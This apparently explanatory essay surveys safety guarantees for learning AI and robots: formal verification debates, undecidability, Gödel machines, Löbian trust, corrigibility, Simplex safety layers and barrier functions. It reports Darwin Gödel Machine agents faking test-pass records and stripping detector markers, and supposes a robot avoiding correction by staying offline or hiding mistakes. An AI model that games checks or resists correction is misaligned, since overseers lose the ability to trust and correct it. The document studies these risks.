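All these proofs concern what a network computes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes proofs about what will happen to people. The proposal requires a safety specification, which states what the system must achieve or avoid, and a world model, which describes how the surroundings respond to the system. The world model need not be a learned simulator, and it should overestimate the dangers where possible. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. For the robot with the tea, the specification might limit the chance of scalding the child to one in a million deliveries. The world model would have to describe how she crawls and grabs, and how tea spills.

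Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in a 2023 paper that provable safety was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning such systems unless they come with at least quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling medicines. He also describes a way to avoid verifying a large network directly. Software extracts the algorithm the network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code, and proves the code correct. His example, which he calls a toy, is a network that adds numbers. A robot's judgement about mugs and toddlers may not reduce to code that is so easy to check.

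Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but nobody proved that it would land safely. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

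He also argues that nobody can specify "harm" precisely enough for a proof. For instance, to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, researchers might have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on the post calls this argument unfair because the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens.

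Dickson discusses DNA, drones and cars, but the same difficulty arises in a home. A manufacturer could specify that the robot never leaves a drink hotter than 50 °C on a surface lower than 1 metre. That would rule out the low table, but it would not help if the child had learned to push a chair up to the kitchen counter. There are also too many household rules of this kind to list.

Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as everything in it is true. For example, it can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. Similarly, a manufacturer does not need to predict where the child will crawl if it can safely assume that she never exceeds, say, 1 metre per second. The robot described earlier, walking at that speed, takes one second and 0.75 metres to stop.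 In that second the child can cover at most 1 metre, so the robot will not hit her if it starts to stop whenever she is within 1.75 metres. The proof covers every path she might take. However, the robot will spend much of its time standing still in a small living room.

Ammann's reply works well for collisions, where a few numbers describe the danger. It is much less convincing for semantic hazards, because a manufacturer cannot put a limit on dangers it has not thought of. In comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology this way, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. That question also applies to friendliness in the third sense, for example if a robot learned to win the parents' praise by hiding its mistakes.

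Monitoring still seems useful when a system has a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions, such as the child's top speed, and a monitor can check whether they still hold. The critic who used the word "risible" therefore seems mistaken in adding that monitoring would be pointless if the system's makers really had a guarantee. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the simulation is, but a monitor could compare it with the real ball and switch to a backup controller if they disagreed.

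Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that a specification can include probabilities, so the aim is a calculable limit on the failure rate. Such a limit fits the one-in-a-million target for the tea, but it would be only as reliable as the figures for how often toddlers grab mugs.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another participant, who favours verified software, replied that engineers can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but not that no series of innocent actions will ever cause trouble somewhere else, because somebody would first have to describe everything that could go wrong. Omohundro later said he mainly wanted to protect infrastructure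 such as software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI. That is a much more modest aim than proving that a robot with a large neural network will always act safely.

Since mid-2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal through a programme that Ammann now directs. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), a programme leader explained that AI was improving so quickly that many of the abilities they had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway.

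AI is already helping with part of the work. Over two months, an AI coding tool wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that finished a close second in the 2026 competition. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help people model the world or specify harm. A better verifier for networks is not evidence that it will.

His last objection is especially relevant to a robot that keeps learning. He asks how anyone would know, even with a correct proof, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the problems the programme still has to solve. A manufacturer could partly solve it by having the robot compute a digital fingerprint of its weights after every update and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in the proof. This check would detect a change to even a single weight, but it would not detect worn-out brakes.

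## Whether a machine can prove its own changes safe

In the proofs described so far, engineers check a network from outside. A robot that rewrites its own software could instead be required to prove that each change is safe before making it. Yampolskiy and Fox ask for something similar in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which challenges researchers to build systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, a machine improves itself and then uses its better abilities to improve itself again.

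This is friendliness in the third sense, which concerns goals. Yampolskiy and Fox want the safety mechanism to keep working through thousands of generations without human help. Ideally, each generation would prove that it and any upgrade are safe, and outsiders could examine the proof. They don't expect a rule about behaviour to last that long, because a machine much cleverer than people could probably get around it. The machine therefore needs safe goals from the beginning.

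They cite de Garis among those who doubt that anyone can do this, and take the doubts seriously. Errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, and a single bug would invalidate the guarantee. A short circuit could also alter a program already proved correct.

Yampolskiy and Fox are writing about machines with human intelligence or above. The demand on the robot with the tea would be more modest. If it worked out a new way of carrying mugs, it would have to prove, before using the new method, that it would still rank the child's safety above quick delivery.

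### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is friendly. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which covers every property that depends on what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Whether a program will ever tip a mug over a child is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 1,000 lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

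In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use a program designed to defeat its checker to explain why no perfect checker for friendliness can exist. Suppose one did, and a programmer put a copy of it inside a robot's controller and had the controller run it on the controller's own code. The controller spills the tea on the child if the result is "friendly" and carries the tea safely if the result is "unfriendly", so the checker is wrong in both cases.

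No manufacturer would build such a controller on purpose, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, see a practical counterpart in systems that learn to predict what an automatic check will accept, and then satisfy the check instead of its purpose. They prove that no automatic check that must work for all programs can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Adding randomness doesn't help, because if a check used coin flips and was wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could try every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely answer, giving the perfect check that the proof rules out. Hiding the check from the learning system makes the bad cases harder to find but doesn't remove them. The proof does not apply to a check that consults a person, since a person is not an algorithm.

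Rice's theorem still allows useful checkers. A checker can be right about almost every program people write, or it can report "don't know" when it cannot decide. It can also reject some safe programs but never accept an unsafe one. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. The last section's proof about a controller with one weight is sound, and it covers infinitely many programs, one for each weight from 0 to 0.4.

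### Can anyone contain an arbitrary program?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. They imagined a machine that can run any program and takes the state of the world as input. To contain it, a control procedure would have to stop the machine whenever it was going to harm people and let it run otherwise.

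Their proof uses a program that runs another program, T, and harms somebody if and only if T finishes. A procedure that could always predict the harm could therefore tell whether any program will finish. This is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve it, so no procedure can always predict the harm.

The proof rules out only a perfect procedure. A control procedure that sometimes stopped a harmless machine would fail the proof's definition of containment, but a family might be happy with it. The proof also shows only that any procedure would fail on some programs, and a given robot's program need not be one of them.

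Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers. They argue that this cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input to help with epidemics or climate change. Even if they are right about such machines, a home robot's speed controller needs none of these things.

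Melo and colleagues accept that the general problem is undecidable but emphasise that it concerns arbitrary programs. Designers can start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, rather than trying to judge a program after it is written. They can build an unlimited number of programs this way, all safe by construction.

An ordinary neural network is a promising component because it performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes. Its input also has a fixed length, so someone could in principle check every possible input, but there are far too many to check in practice. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 × 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

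Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it and replacing any unacceptable one with a safe default. The guarantee is only as good as the function that judges the outputs, and they acknowledge that writing this function is the main difficulty. In the tea example, the function would have to recognise that a low table is within a toddler's reach.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, discusses another problem, which comes from running the network repeatedly. Each run finishes, but an agent that keeps running the network may never stop. The function may also approve each output without judging the whole series. For example, it might be safe for the robot to put down a mug while standing guard over it, and safe for it to walk to the kitchen, but unsafe to do one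 after the other. The 2024 version proposes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check the whole series, but doesn't make the series safe.

They also answer the objection that real computers have limited memory, so Turing's result does not strictly apply to them. Checking a finite computer exhaustively would require a much larger computer, and checking that one would require a still larger one. So a robot cannot verify its replacement by working through everything the replacement might do, and would have to reason about it in general terms.

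### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that would do this. It is a theoretical design, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, and it changes its own software only after proving that the change is useful. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs.
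2. Its software also contains axioms, which are statements the proofs may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the goal.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the software. For each one, it tries to prove that switching now would serve the goal better than leaving the software alone and continuing the search.
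4. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the switch. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.
5. If it finds none, the software stays as it is.

The goal is a formula for utility, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

utility = expected value of (reward now + reward at the next step + … + reward at the last step)

Suppose the robot with the tea worked this way, and earned 1 point for delivering the tea by the long way around the child and 2 points for taking the shortcut, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scalding her. If the robot loses 20,000 points for a scald, the shortcut earns an average of 2 − 20,000/10,000 = 0 points. The robot could prove that the shortcut is worse and would take the long way, even if it had never spilled any tea. With the same clean record, a robot that learned only from its own experience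 would probably take the shortcut.

If the manufacturer had instead set the penalty for a scald at 5,000 points, the shortcut would be worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. The machine would switch to it, and its proof would be correct, because the proof shows only that a change serves the stated goal. The proof also relies on the 1 in 10,000 chance of a scald, which somebody would have to supply as an axiom or derive from other axioms about toddlers and hot tea.

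The comparison with continuing to search matters because it takes account of every rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is better by the stated goal than waiting for an alternative. The machine also uses its present goal to judge any rewrite that would change that goal. This comes close to what Yampolskiy and Fox want, which is for a machine to "provably retain" its values.

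A machine that requires a proof before each change must pass up some good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Moser and colleagues show that, in their model, a check that accepts only updates with valid proofs will miss infinitely many real improvements. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by such limits, since people couldn't do much with a change that nobody can prove useful either. He also considers the infinite range of cases in Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime.

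A family would probably accept a robot that misses a few improvements, because it would still be safe. False axioms would be more dangerous. For example, the axioms might describe the robot's brakes as they were before they wore out.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The Gödel machine can replace its own proof searcher. The natural argument for a new searcher is that it will make only changes it has proved useful, and whatever it proves is true, so its changes will be useful. But the machine cannot in general prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true if the new searcher uses the same proof system.

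The reason is Löb's theorem. For any statement P, a system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can already prove P.

If a system could prove that all its proofs are reliable, it could prove "if this system can prove that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 2 + 2 = 5, which would make its proofs worthless. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It also cannot prove this about a successor with the same proof system, because the two can prove exactly the same things.

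For example, tonight's robot might design a better planner for tomorrow. Tomorrow's robot will take a new route past the child only after proving the route safe. Tonight's robot cannot conclude from this that the route will be safe. It would have to prove that itself, and a better planner would be of little use if the robot had to do all of tomorrow's planning tonight.

The successor may still be safe. Mathematicians trust arithmetic without a proof from within arithmetic that it is consistent, and engineers could use a stronger proof system to show that the robot's own system is reliable. The robot could likewise verify each successor by giving it a weaker proof system than its own. But then every generation could prove less than the one before, a serious handicap over the thousands of generations that Yampolskiy and Fox have in mind.

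### Tiling agents and trust in a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if its important properties repeat from one version to the next. They argued that a useful theory must allow for an agent that cannot predict exactly what its successor will do and has to trust the successor because of its general properties.

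Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, follow a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, who noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. An agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor's conclusions without claiming to have proved them all. They then look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself.

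Their argument compares a robot that alters its circuits with a soldering iron to one that only pretends to, then behaves exactly as the altered robot would have. If the results depend only on behaviour, the robot gains nothing by making the real change. An agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in one calculation therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent could plan for everything at once. They prove a similar result for an agent that decides how to act as each situation arises, but this result needs stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one response and may not lead to further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its best future action will be without knowing what that action is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will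 be before you have found it. They expect even the improved results they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

Others have since tried to relax these requirements. *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that an error in the agent's estimate of its future action carries over to the final result without growing, though the agent would still have to reduce the error towards zero as it learned. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. One participant in the online discussion *seeking collaborators* has lost interest in approaches that tackle Löb's theorem directly, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and raise fewer suspicions.

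A robot can avoid the obstacle by accepting a high probability that each change is safe instead of requiring a proof, but the risk accumulates with every update. Suppose each new version has a 99.9% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, independently of the others. After a year of nightly updates, the chance that the original goals have survived is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. After 1,000 updates it is about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 updates, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per update.

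These theorems also cover only the changes that an agent chooses to make. In most of the experiments described earlier, a training procedure changed the model in ways the model did not choose. A robot with no reason to modify its goals could still lose its caution through catastrophic forgetting.

### Would a robot protect its own goals?

Yampolskiy and Fox suggest that the machine itself may help. They draw on Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a system will tend to protect its goals from change, because changing a goal makes the system less likely to achieve it. The exception is a system that has a goal of having different goals. Yampolskiy and Fox quote an illustration by Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi, who did not want to kill people, would not knowingly have taken a pill that made him want to.

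In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues stated the argument mathematically and found that it depends on two conditions. The agent must anticipate how a change to itself will affect its later actions, and it must judge those actions by its present goal.

A robot that failed the first condition might adopt a quicker way of carrying tea without foreseeing that it would then pass closer to the child. If it failed the second, it would judge the future by whatever goal it would have by then. It could then change its goal to standing in the kitchen, which it could achieve perfectly without effort. As Moser and colleagues note, this kind of analysis assumes that the agent can evaluate the outcomes, which would be difficult in a house with a toddler.

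Gandhi also knew what the pill would do, but a robot whose parameters change overnight in response to the parents' praise may have no part that compares its goals before and after the change. Without such a part, the robot would not detect a threat to its friendliness, so Omohundro's argument gives little reason to expect the robot to protect it.

### Protecting the wrong goal

If a robot did protect its goals, it would protect bad ones too. Suppose the manufacturer mistakenly gave the robot a goal that counts only the cups it delivers, and it delivers 35 a week by passing close to the child. An engineer offers a correction that would make it keep its distance and deliver 28 a week. Judged by the robot's present goal, the correction would mean an expected loss of 350 cups over the next 50 weeks. A robot that met both of Everitt's conditions would therefore have a reason to avoid the correction,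 for example by staying offline when the update was due.

A proof that the robot's goals will never change would make this problem worse, because it would apply equally to a flawed goal. Yampolskiy and Fox propose defining the right goals before building the machine. This is hard even for a household, where a rule about hot drinks that suits a toddler will be a nuisance when she is twelve.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues treat this as another question of trust, in which the machine must let people change it. They want it neither to prevent changes nor to encourage them, since a robot that manipulated its owners into changing it would also be a problem. Their theorems are still too abstract to show how to build such a robot.

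A robot that accepted every correction would not be safe either. A visitor could persuade it to ignore the child, or the parents could do so by accident. The manufacturer could reduce the conflict by storing the goal where the robot's learning cannot alter it and letting only authorised engineers change it. The robot would not need to want to be corrected, but it would have to be unable to stop the engineers. Yampolskiy and Fox would not rely on that for a machine far more intelligent than people, but it seems much more plausible for a robot that does household tasks such as carrying tea.

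### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents the best-known attempt to build something like a Gödel machine, a software agent that writes code and can rewrite the code that controls it. The agent makes a change and tests the result instead of proving that the change is useful.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round, it selects some of them as parents, and each parent edits a copy of its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, the system adds it to the archive; otherwise, the system discards it. Because the system keeps many agents, not just the best, it can return to an older design that later turns out to be a good starting point.

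The trials raised the share of problems the agent solved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model inside the agent stayed frozen, so the gains came from changes to the code around it.

Some of the agents also gamed their checks. One produced a record showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The researchers then rewarded agents for avoiding such false records, which they detected by looking for certain markers in the output. One agent responded by removing the markers, which the researchers had told it not to change, and the detector gave it a perfect score.

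A Gödel machine with correct axioms could not have benefited from this trick, because it would have had to prove that removing the markers served the real goal. But its designers would have had to define that goal mathematically. If they had defined honesty as the absence of suspicious markers, the machine could have proved that removing them served the goal as defined.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also did not let its agents change how the system maintained the archive or selected parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, as able to edit the procedure by which they make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. Of these, Live-SWE-Agent is probably the closest to a home robot that changes while in use.

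Trials can also mislead without any cheating. Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can raise the score on a timed test while the system gets steadily worse. A time limit does defeat programs that contain their own checker, because the checker has to run the program for the full time allowed, so a program that also runs the checker will always run out of time.

Suppose a robot can do ten jobs correctly, but does them all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. The first update speeds up one job but leaves the robot unable to do another. Its score rises to 1, although it can now do only nine jobs. Each later update also speeds up one job and makes the robot unable to do another.

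| Updates accepted | Jobs done within the time limit | Jobs done at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A check based on the test score would approve all five updates. In a home, one of the lost jobs might be waiting as long as it takes for a child to move away before pouring the tea. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would show the loss. They leave open how quickly a system could get worse if it learned when the longer tests were due.

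## A fixed safety layer around the learning part

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by not trying to verify the part of the robot that learns. They let that part change freely and put a small safety layer, which learning cannot change, between it and the motors. This layer can alter or stop the robot's commands. Nobody then has to predict what a year of praise for quick tea will do to the robot, because the layer limits its movements whatever the robot has learned.

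A fixed safety layer is the strongest engineering answer to de Garis. His argument assumes that nobody can limit what learning does to a machine. A safety layer limits the movements that result from learning, though not the learning itself. It also covers a gap that earlier checks leave. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that neither testing nor verification before deployment can guarantee that a system with learned parts will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated.

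### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the best-known arrangement of this kind Simplex. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three components:

- The high-performance controller does the work. It can be a learned policy about which nobody has proved anything.
- The safe controller is much simpler, and may do no more than bring the robot to a halt.
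- The safety monitor watches the robot's state. When danger approaches, it disconnects the high-performance controller and lets the safe one take over.

In the tea example, the learned policy could choose the route, the grip and the speed, while a short program applied the brakes if the distance to the child fell below a limit. Engineers would have to verify only the program and the brakes. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described Simplex, then about 20 years old, as increasingly important for controllers that use machine learning. One of Simplex's original uses was to update control software safely while a system was running, which is close to what a home robot does when it learns overnight.

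The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues tried this on a rotating arm that balances a pole upright. They calculated a region of positions and speeds from which the safe controller can bring the pole back, and the monitor has to switch to that controller before the neural network takes the pole outside the region. For a wheeled rover, where this calculation is much harder, they used limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

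The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the learning part. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does this when the system is safe and stable again. If the robot stopped whenever the child was within 1 metre and restarted once she was farther away, it might keep stopping and starting as she rocked on the spot. A common solution is to use two limits, so that the robot stops at 1 metre but restarts only at, say, 1.5 metres.

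Engineers disagree about how much of this they must verify in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school relies entirely on verifying the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The other does not assume the backup controller is safe, and has the computer predict during operation where it would lead. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that such checks can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. A home robot could similarly check, before each step, whether it could still stop short of the child afterwards. If not, it would carry out the last stopping plan that had passed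 the check.

### How early the robot must brake

The robot with the tea earlier took half a second to react. A safety layer with its own distance sensor and no large model to run could plausibly react in 0.1 seconds. If the robot walks at 1 metre per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.35 metres

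If the layer starts responding when the child is at least 0.35 metres away, and she stays still, the robot will not reach her, whichever route the policy chose.

If wear halves the braking deceleration, the stopping distance becomes 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.6 metres. A layer that still uses the old figure will start to stop the robot only when the child is 0.35 metres away, and the robot will hit the child at about 0.7 metres per second. The layer's program has not changed since the factory and the proof about it contains no error, but the proof assumed the original braking deceleration.

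If the child may also crawl towards the robot at up to 1 metre per second, as assumed earlier, the layer must respond sooner. Including the delay, the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop with good brakes and 1.1 seconds with worn ones.

| Brakes | Robot travels | Child can travel | Respond when she is within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As new | 0.35 m | 0.6 m | 0.95 m |
| Worn | 0.6 m | 1.1 m | 1.7 m |

The manufacturer could use the figures for worn brakes from the beginning, but the robot would then stop more often than it needs to. It could also have the robot measure its braking regularly on an empty stretch of floor and lower its top speed as the brakes wear. At 0.74 metres per second, a robot with worn brakes again needs only 0.35 metres to stop for a child who stays still.

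### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either leaves the policy in control or replaces it. Many newer safety layers instead adjust the policy's commands by varying amounts, using a control barrier function. This is a formula, h, that turns the robot's state into a number that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it.

Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the child. If d is its distance from her in metres, a suitable formula is h = d − 0.5. The layer allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

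rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that an engineer chooses. The condition limits how fast the safety margin h can shrink, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. When h reaches zero, it may not shrink at all, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there, a property engineers call forward invariance. Some older formulations did not let h fall even when it was large, so a robot at the far end of the room could never take a step towards the child. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes such formulations as too restrictive.

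If the robot approaches a motionless child at speed v, h falls by v every second, and the condition becomes v ≤ α × (d − 0.5). If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away and 0.1 metres per second from 0.6 metres away.

The layer then looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy gave:

safe command = the command u that makes |u − policy's command|² smallest, among those that satisfy the condition

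Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the child, and the policy commands it to move towards her at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.3. The layer cuts the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy had commanded an approach at 0.4, the layer would not have changed the command.

The calculation uses the policy's command but does not depend on how the policy produced it, so the policy can change every night without affecting the proof. The proof does depend on a mathematical description of how the robot responds to commands. A heavy robot cannot change speed at once, so my example's formula would need an extra term for the stopping distance. Disturbances such as a slippery floor also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within an enlarged version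 of the safe region, so an engineer who wants half a metre of clearance should specify somewhat more.

### Limits on speed and force

The robot can also have limits that apply whether or not it has detected anyone. Limiting its speed reduces the energy it can bring to a collision. A 60 kg robot has 30 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but only 7.5 at half that speed. Limiting the motors' torque restricts how hard an arm can push. If a shoulder motor can deliver at most 10 newton-metres, a hand half a metre away can push steadily with about 20 newtons at most. A swinging arm can hit harder than it can push, so it needs a speed limit too. Limits in the motors' electronics do not depend on a learned policy, unlike the force setting in GentleHumanoid.

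Some companies already keep their robots weak and slow, partly for safety, as de Garis suggested for his homebots. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Brad Porter, the head of the robot maker Cobot, says its robots don't need to put much energy into the space around them. They move at walking speed and have a modest grip. A family may want a stronger robot at home. Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist in Mint (2026), notes that a robot that can't use force can't carry a suitcase.

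### What the layer takes for granted

A safety layer protects the child only if the learning part cannot bypass it. Every command to the motors must pass through the layer, and the learning software must not be able to write to the layer's memory. Nesti and colleagues achieve this on a single chip with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, while the other runs the monitor and the safe controller and handles the sensors and motors. If the network crashes, responds too late or is hacked, the safety functions can keep running. This is a workable version of the BIOS safeguard that de Garis's correspondent proposed.

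The layer also needs correct information. If the child is behind the sofa or a sensor is faulty, the layer may allow a movement that hits her. Separate sensors help because a layer that relied on the learner's perception could miss the child if that perception got worse. Fort Robotics combines a robot's sensors with others mounted in the room.

Finally, the safety layer protects against a hazard only if someone has specified it. The layer in the examples above keeps the robot away from the child but would let it put hot tea on the low table, where the child could reach it.

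### Layers that recognise hot tea

Several groups have tried to extend the layer to cover semantic hazards. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm build a three-dimensional map of the objects on a table, then used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify which situations would be dangerous given what the arm was holding. For a cup of water near a laptop, the constraints could be to keep the cup upright, keep it from going above the laptop and approach the laptop cautiously. The software turned the forbidden space above the laptop into a barrier function.

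People then steered the arm by remote control. With a cup of water and some books on the table, a filter that accounted only for collisions and the arm's physical limits allowed violations 65% of the time. The semantic filter allowed none in this or any other scene over 40 runs. In a kitchen, it also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove.

The zero counts only violations of rules the system itself had generated, so it would not include a danger that GPT-4o missed. In a separate test, the model found 99% of the constraints on the researchers' list, though 40% of those it proposed were not on the list. Brunke and colleagues had adjusted its instructions until it did well on these examples, so it might miss more in an unfamiliar kitchen. The scenes were also static, apart from whatever the arm was moving, whereas a toddler in a real home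 could move after the robot had mapped the room.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that writes rules for a mobile robot while the robot is operating. A model uses the robot's camera images to write rules such as "stay out of the area around the wet floor sign". Other software finds the sign in the image and marks the area on a map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of it.

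CORE was tested on Spot, a four-legged robot, in 30 laboratory trials. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller steered it toward somewhere unsafe. CORE handled 26 of the 30 trials correctly, including 13 of the 15 dangerous ones, while a filter that only avoided obstacles did not prevent the unsafe movement in any of the dangerous ones. In one of the four failures, CORE wrote an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, it misidentified objects or put the boundary in the wrong place. The barrier function always enforced the boundary it was given, so the errors came from misreading the situation.

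Writing all the rules beforehand would avoid some of these errors but miss many hazards. In simulation, CORE prevented 93.3% of the dangerous tasks, while a version with rules written before it observed its surroundings prevented 16.6%.

CORE is also slow. Its model takes about 4 seconds to produce rules from an image, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 4 metres. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe if their estimate of how often the model detects a hazard is sound. A robot making five tea deliveries a day could meet that guarantee and still average one unsafe delivery every two days.

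A layer of this kind is no longer small, and nobody can prove that its model will recognise a low table as dangerous. But the manufacturer can freeze that model even if the robot's policy keeps learning. The factory's tests of the model would then still apply, unlike tests of a policy that changes every night. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) goes further and combines a learned model that detects danger with a learned backup controller. An owner can give such a filter a new rule in ordinary language, but both the decision to intervene and the intervention then depend on training.

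### The right rule and a way to obey it

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for any such protection. The rules in force must still express what safety requires in the present situation (validity), and the robot must still have some way to satisfy them (viability). This Berkeley position paper reports no new experiments, but its examples are useful.

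In one of them, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot lifts the lamp without its arm coming near the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher to the floor. A barrier function that kept the arm away from the pitcher would have allowed every movement. To avoid the accident, the robot would have to detect the cord and predict what pulling it would do. If it couldn't see where the cord went, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask somebody.

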